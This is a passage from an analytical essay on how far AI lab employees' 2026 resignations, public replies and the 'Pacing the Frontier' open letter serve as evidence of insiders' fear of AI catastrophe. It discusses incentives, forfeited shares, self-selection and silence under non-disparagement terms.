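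| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | His first shares, two months before they vested | Fame; a nonprofit job; OpenAI shares, which he later pledged to charity |
| O'Callahan, Google, September 2026 | A well-paid job | Work at a software company he co-founded; probably some vested shares |

### Warning without leaving

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In a reply to Coxon's post, he said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thought the risk from present models was low.

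Hubinger kept his job, and his chief executive says similar things about extinction, so giving the 10% figure probably did him little harm. Admitting that there was no plan was less comfortable, because it reflected badly on his own team and investors could read it while the company was preparing to list its shares. The admission could also help him argue for a bigger budget, but few people are better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and it is hard to see why he would deny having one if it existed.

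Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both men's replies. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and later that month Financial Express listed him among those who had recently left over safety.

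These replies support Coxon's account of what people in the industry think much better than they support his claim that the danger is real. He wrote that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Colleagues can confirm or deny that, and several confirmed it. But the four of them have mostly seen the same evidence and talked to the same people, so their agreement that the danger is real adds less than it seems to.

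Hubinger's estimate is not far from those of researchers elsewhere. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey didn't ask about the next decade, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Whether resigning reduces the danger depends on the employee's job. Coxon worked on pretraining and O'Callahan on chips, so by leaving they stopped contributing to something they thought dangerous. A safety researcher who leaves may make the lab less safe, so Hubinger could believe his own estimate and still stay, though listeners may doubt him for not resigning. Engels and Sharma did leave safety jobs, so worried people evidently disagree about where they can do the most good.

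### A letter that the employer endorses

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One version lists 1,171 names, and the total later passed 1,300.

Anthropic employees probably risked little by signing the letter, since Dario Amodei and several other co-founders signed it and the company publicly supported it the same day. For some, not signing may have been more awkward. OpenAI also endorsed the idea behind the letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

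Employees of other companies took a bigger risk. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Junior staff at Meta probably took the greatest risk by signing, since a company would hesitate to punish its chief scientist.

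Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that employees had been circulating the petition before it came out, so most of the eventual signatories had signed by the day their employers endorsed it. Some may have expected trouble for signing, but others may have known that their boss was going to sign.

The letter's mild wording also let people sign even if they doubted the stronger claims about extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the next day, thezvi praises the organizers for asking only for preparation, not for a slowdown now, and for not spelling out the full threat. But this broad appeal makes each signature weaker evidence that the signer is worried. If 80% of worried employees and 40% of unworried ones would sign such a letter, a signature only doubles the odds that an employee is worried.

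The website carries 76 personal comments, from about 6% of the people listed, and some go further than the text they signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to survive. Such comments are better evidence of what employees fear than the signatures are, because no employer had approved the comments.

In 2023, as TIME reported, lab leaders Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei had signed a blunter one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton, who had just left Google, signed it too. Because their bosses had signed, employees could also sign that statement safely.

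The signatories of the 2024 letter were in a different situation because they were asking their own employers to give up a legal power they held over staff. Signing a letter seems to be risky when it asks for something the company doesn't want to give. In July 2026, the leading companies wanted, or at least said they wanted, the same tools as their staff. Huxiu reports that some academics and people in the industry suspected the leading labs of using the 2026 letter to change the rules in their own favor.

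The letter's signatories include people who see unreleased models every day, and their opinion is worth having even if they risked nothing by signing. But they deserve no extra credit for courage, and supporters who call the letter a revolt against the companies are wrong about most of the people who signed it.

### A hundred million views

Coxon's post reached far more people than any earlier resignation. It had over 115 million views by the evening of the next day, according to Mills. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI and about 1 million for Sharma's.

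The shares he gave up don't explain the post's reach, because it already had its 115 million views when Axios reported the news about his equity as a scoop. Sharma had also left Anthropic with a dire warning, and he had no obvious career plan in AI that would let him profit from it, yet his post reached about a hundredth as many people.

Lichtenberg reports that politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. thezvi quotes a *New York* magazine article in which Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress. About five others dropped in and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention.

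The investor Bill Ackman called Coxon's post worrying, and the writer Alex Berenson said that no economic gain justified such a gamble, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the risk. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, but individual readers can't impose one.

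Others thought the post was publicity. Coxon had written in it, "This is not a marketing stunt", but the Polish news site Interia reports that some commentators were not convinced. The denial alone gave them no reason to be, since someone staging a stunt would write the same thing. A stronger argument against the publicity theory is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and having an employee tell 100 million people that the company is gambling with their lives is an unlikely way to promote it. A skeptic could answer that Coxon also described Anthropic as the lab that understood the stakes.

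None of this measures whether giving up the shares made people believe him. A view means someone saw the post, and Forlini's article shows that people can pay attention to a warning without admiring it. We also don't know how the same post would have done if he had waited two months and collected his shares.

Other events could also have affected opinion around the time Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face break-in was less than two months old, and Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. The Politico poll on whether the warnings were a marketing stunt began the day after the essay. If opinion moved that week, a poll couldn't separate the effect of Coxon, a researcher who had given up his shares, from that of Amodei, a chief executive who had kept his. The lawmakers had other sources too, and according to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar had already become worried by reading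 Soares's book.

Lichtenberg offers two more explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centers that spring, so by September they were more receptive to bad news about AI. The other is an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, point out that this can happen with true claims as well as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether he was right.

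People have also credited him with effects he may not have had. The Israeli article *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, in Globes, says in its headline that his post delayed OpenAI's trillion-dollar stock market listing, but acknowledges that OpenAI may only have announced a delay it had already planned.

### What leavers can gain

A person who resigns publicly may get interviews, a book deal or a job at a grant-funded organization. These rewards cast doubt on the person's sincerity only to the extent that they could be expected beforehand. When Coxon resigned, the best comparison was Leike's 6.1 million views, and Sharma's post had drawn far fewer. Coxon could have hoped for a week of attention, but hardly for as much as he got. Anyone who resigned after him could hope for more, so later resignations are slightly weaker evidence of sincerity unless the person, like O'Callahan,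 has a record of worrying about AI risk.

Safety jobs are attractive, especially now that donors are spending so much. Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, said that he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk in his next role. But someone who wanted money would rarely choose a safety job. Engels had offers from two of the richest startups in the world when he joined METR, a nonprofit, which presumably pays less. Some people who resign go straight to a competitor. Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and in July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of Anthropic.

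Another objection is that many employees who resign have already been paid. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, resigned after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. A person with a few million dollars in shares can afford a year without a salary, so their resignation is weak evidence of sincerity. But the shares don't give them a reason to exaggerate the danger, because anyone who still holds shares loses money if the public becomes alarmed.

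The most serious objection is that people who resign select themselves. If the labs employed 10,000 people and ten resigned in a year because they feared a catastrophe, the share of staff who were badly frightened could be 1% or 50%. The resignations would be good evidence that some insiders are frightened enough to leave, but weak evidence of what the other 9,990 think.

The employees who remain are a selected group too. O'Callahan had heard that some of the people most strongly opposed to AI had already left Google DeepMind. Such departures lower the average level of concern among staff, even if nobody changes their mind. A lab could then truthfully report that few of its staff expect a disaster.

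### Who is missing from the record

Defenders of employees who resign reply that many worried employees never speak up. Non-disparagement terms are the clearest reason. If a company can take back people's shares for criticizing it, their silence is not evidence that they approve of it. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 40 of them consider it reckless, and 36 of those keep quiet to protect their shares. An outsider hears four critics and may conclude that the other 96 were satisfied.

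Labs also discourage current employees from speaking in public. thezvi says this is why interviews about extinction, like a recent set by the safety organization Palisade Research, mostly feature former staff. Hubinger and Marks show that at least senior people at Anthropic can speak publicly, but they may be able to say things that a new hire can't.

This reply has a weakness, because employees who aren't worried are silent too. They have no reason to resign in protest, so both sides can claim that the silent employees agree with them.

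O'Callahan's 2025 post gives some rare evidence of what employees at an AI company think about the risks. He spent three weeks visiting Google DeepMind offices around the world and asked colleagues about mass unemployment and extinction. Nobody he met raised these subjects unprompted, but most people were willing to talk once he did. They generally doubted that human-level AI would be good for humanity, but thought it was inevitable and that if they didn't build it, someone else would. He didn't think he had met anyone who was strongly confident that disaster would be avoided. People who expected human-level AI to take a long time were the most relaxed.

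These were informal chats with a man who was openly worried, and some colleagues may have agreed with him to be polite. He also asked several of them whether they expected Google to offer erotic chat, and some said they would quit if it did. O'Callahan found it interesting that they were more willing to quit over that than over a threat to human existence. Perhaps they didn't fully believe in the threat, or found it easier to refuse a particular product than to leave a career over a danger that may never arrive.

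After he resigned, O'Callahan also addressed the suspicion that such warnings are a sales tactic. Ifeng's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider's reporting, quotes him as saying he considered worried insiders sincere and had seen no hard evidence of people hyping the risk to raise share prices or shut out competitors. As an engineer on a chip team, he might not have seen such evidence even if it existed, because executives would be unlikely to discuss such a plan with him.

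Alex Turner, another former Google DeepMind researcher, asked for legal protection for whistleblowers in a statement for a Senate hearing that autumn. Protected employees would risk less by speaking, so their warnings would be less impressive as sacrifices. But protection would also lead some of the 36 people in the example who kept quiet to speak up, which seems well worth the loss. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab, run by outsiders, would help more because it would also count the employees who aren't worried.
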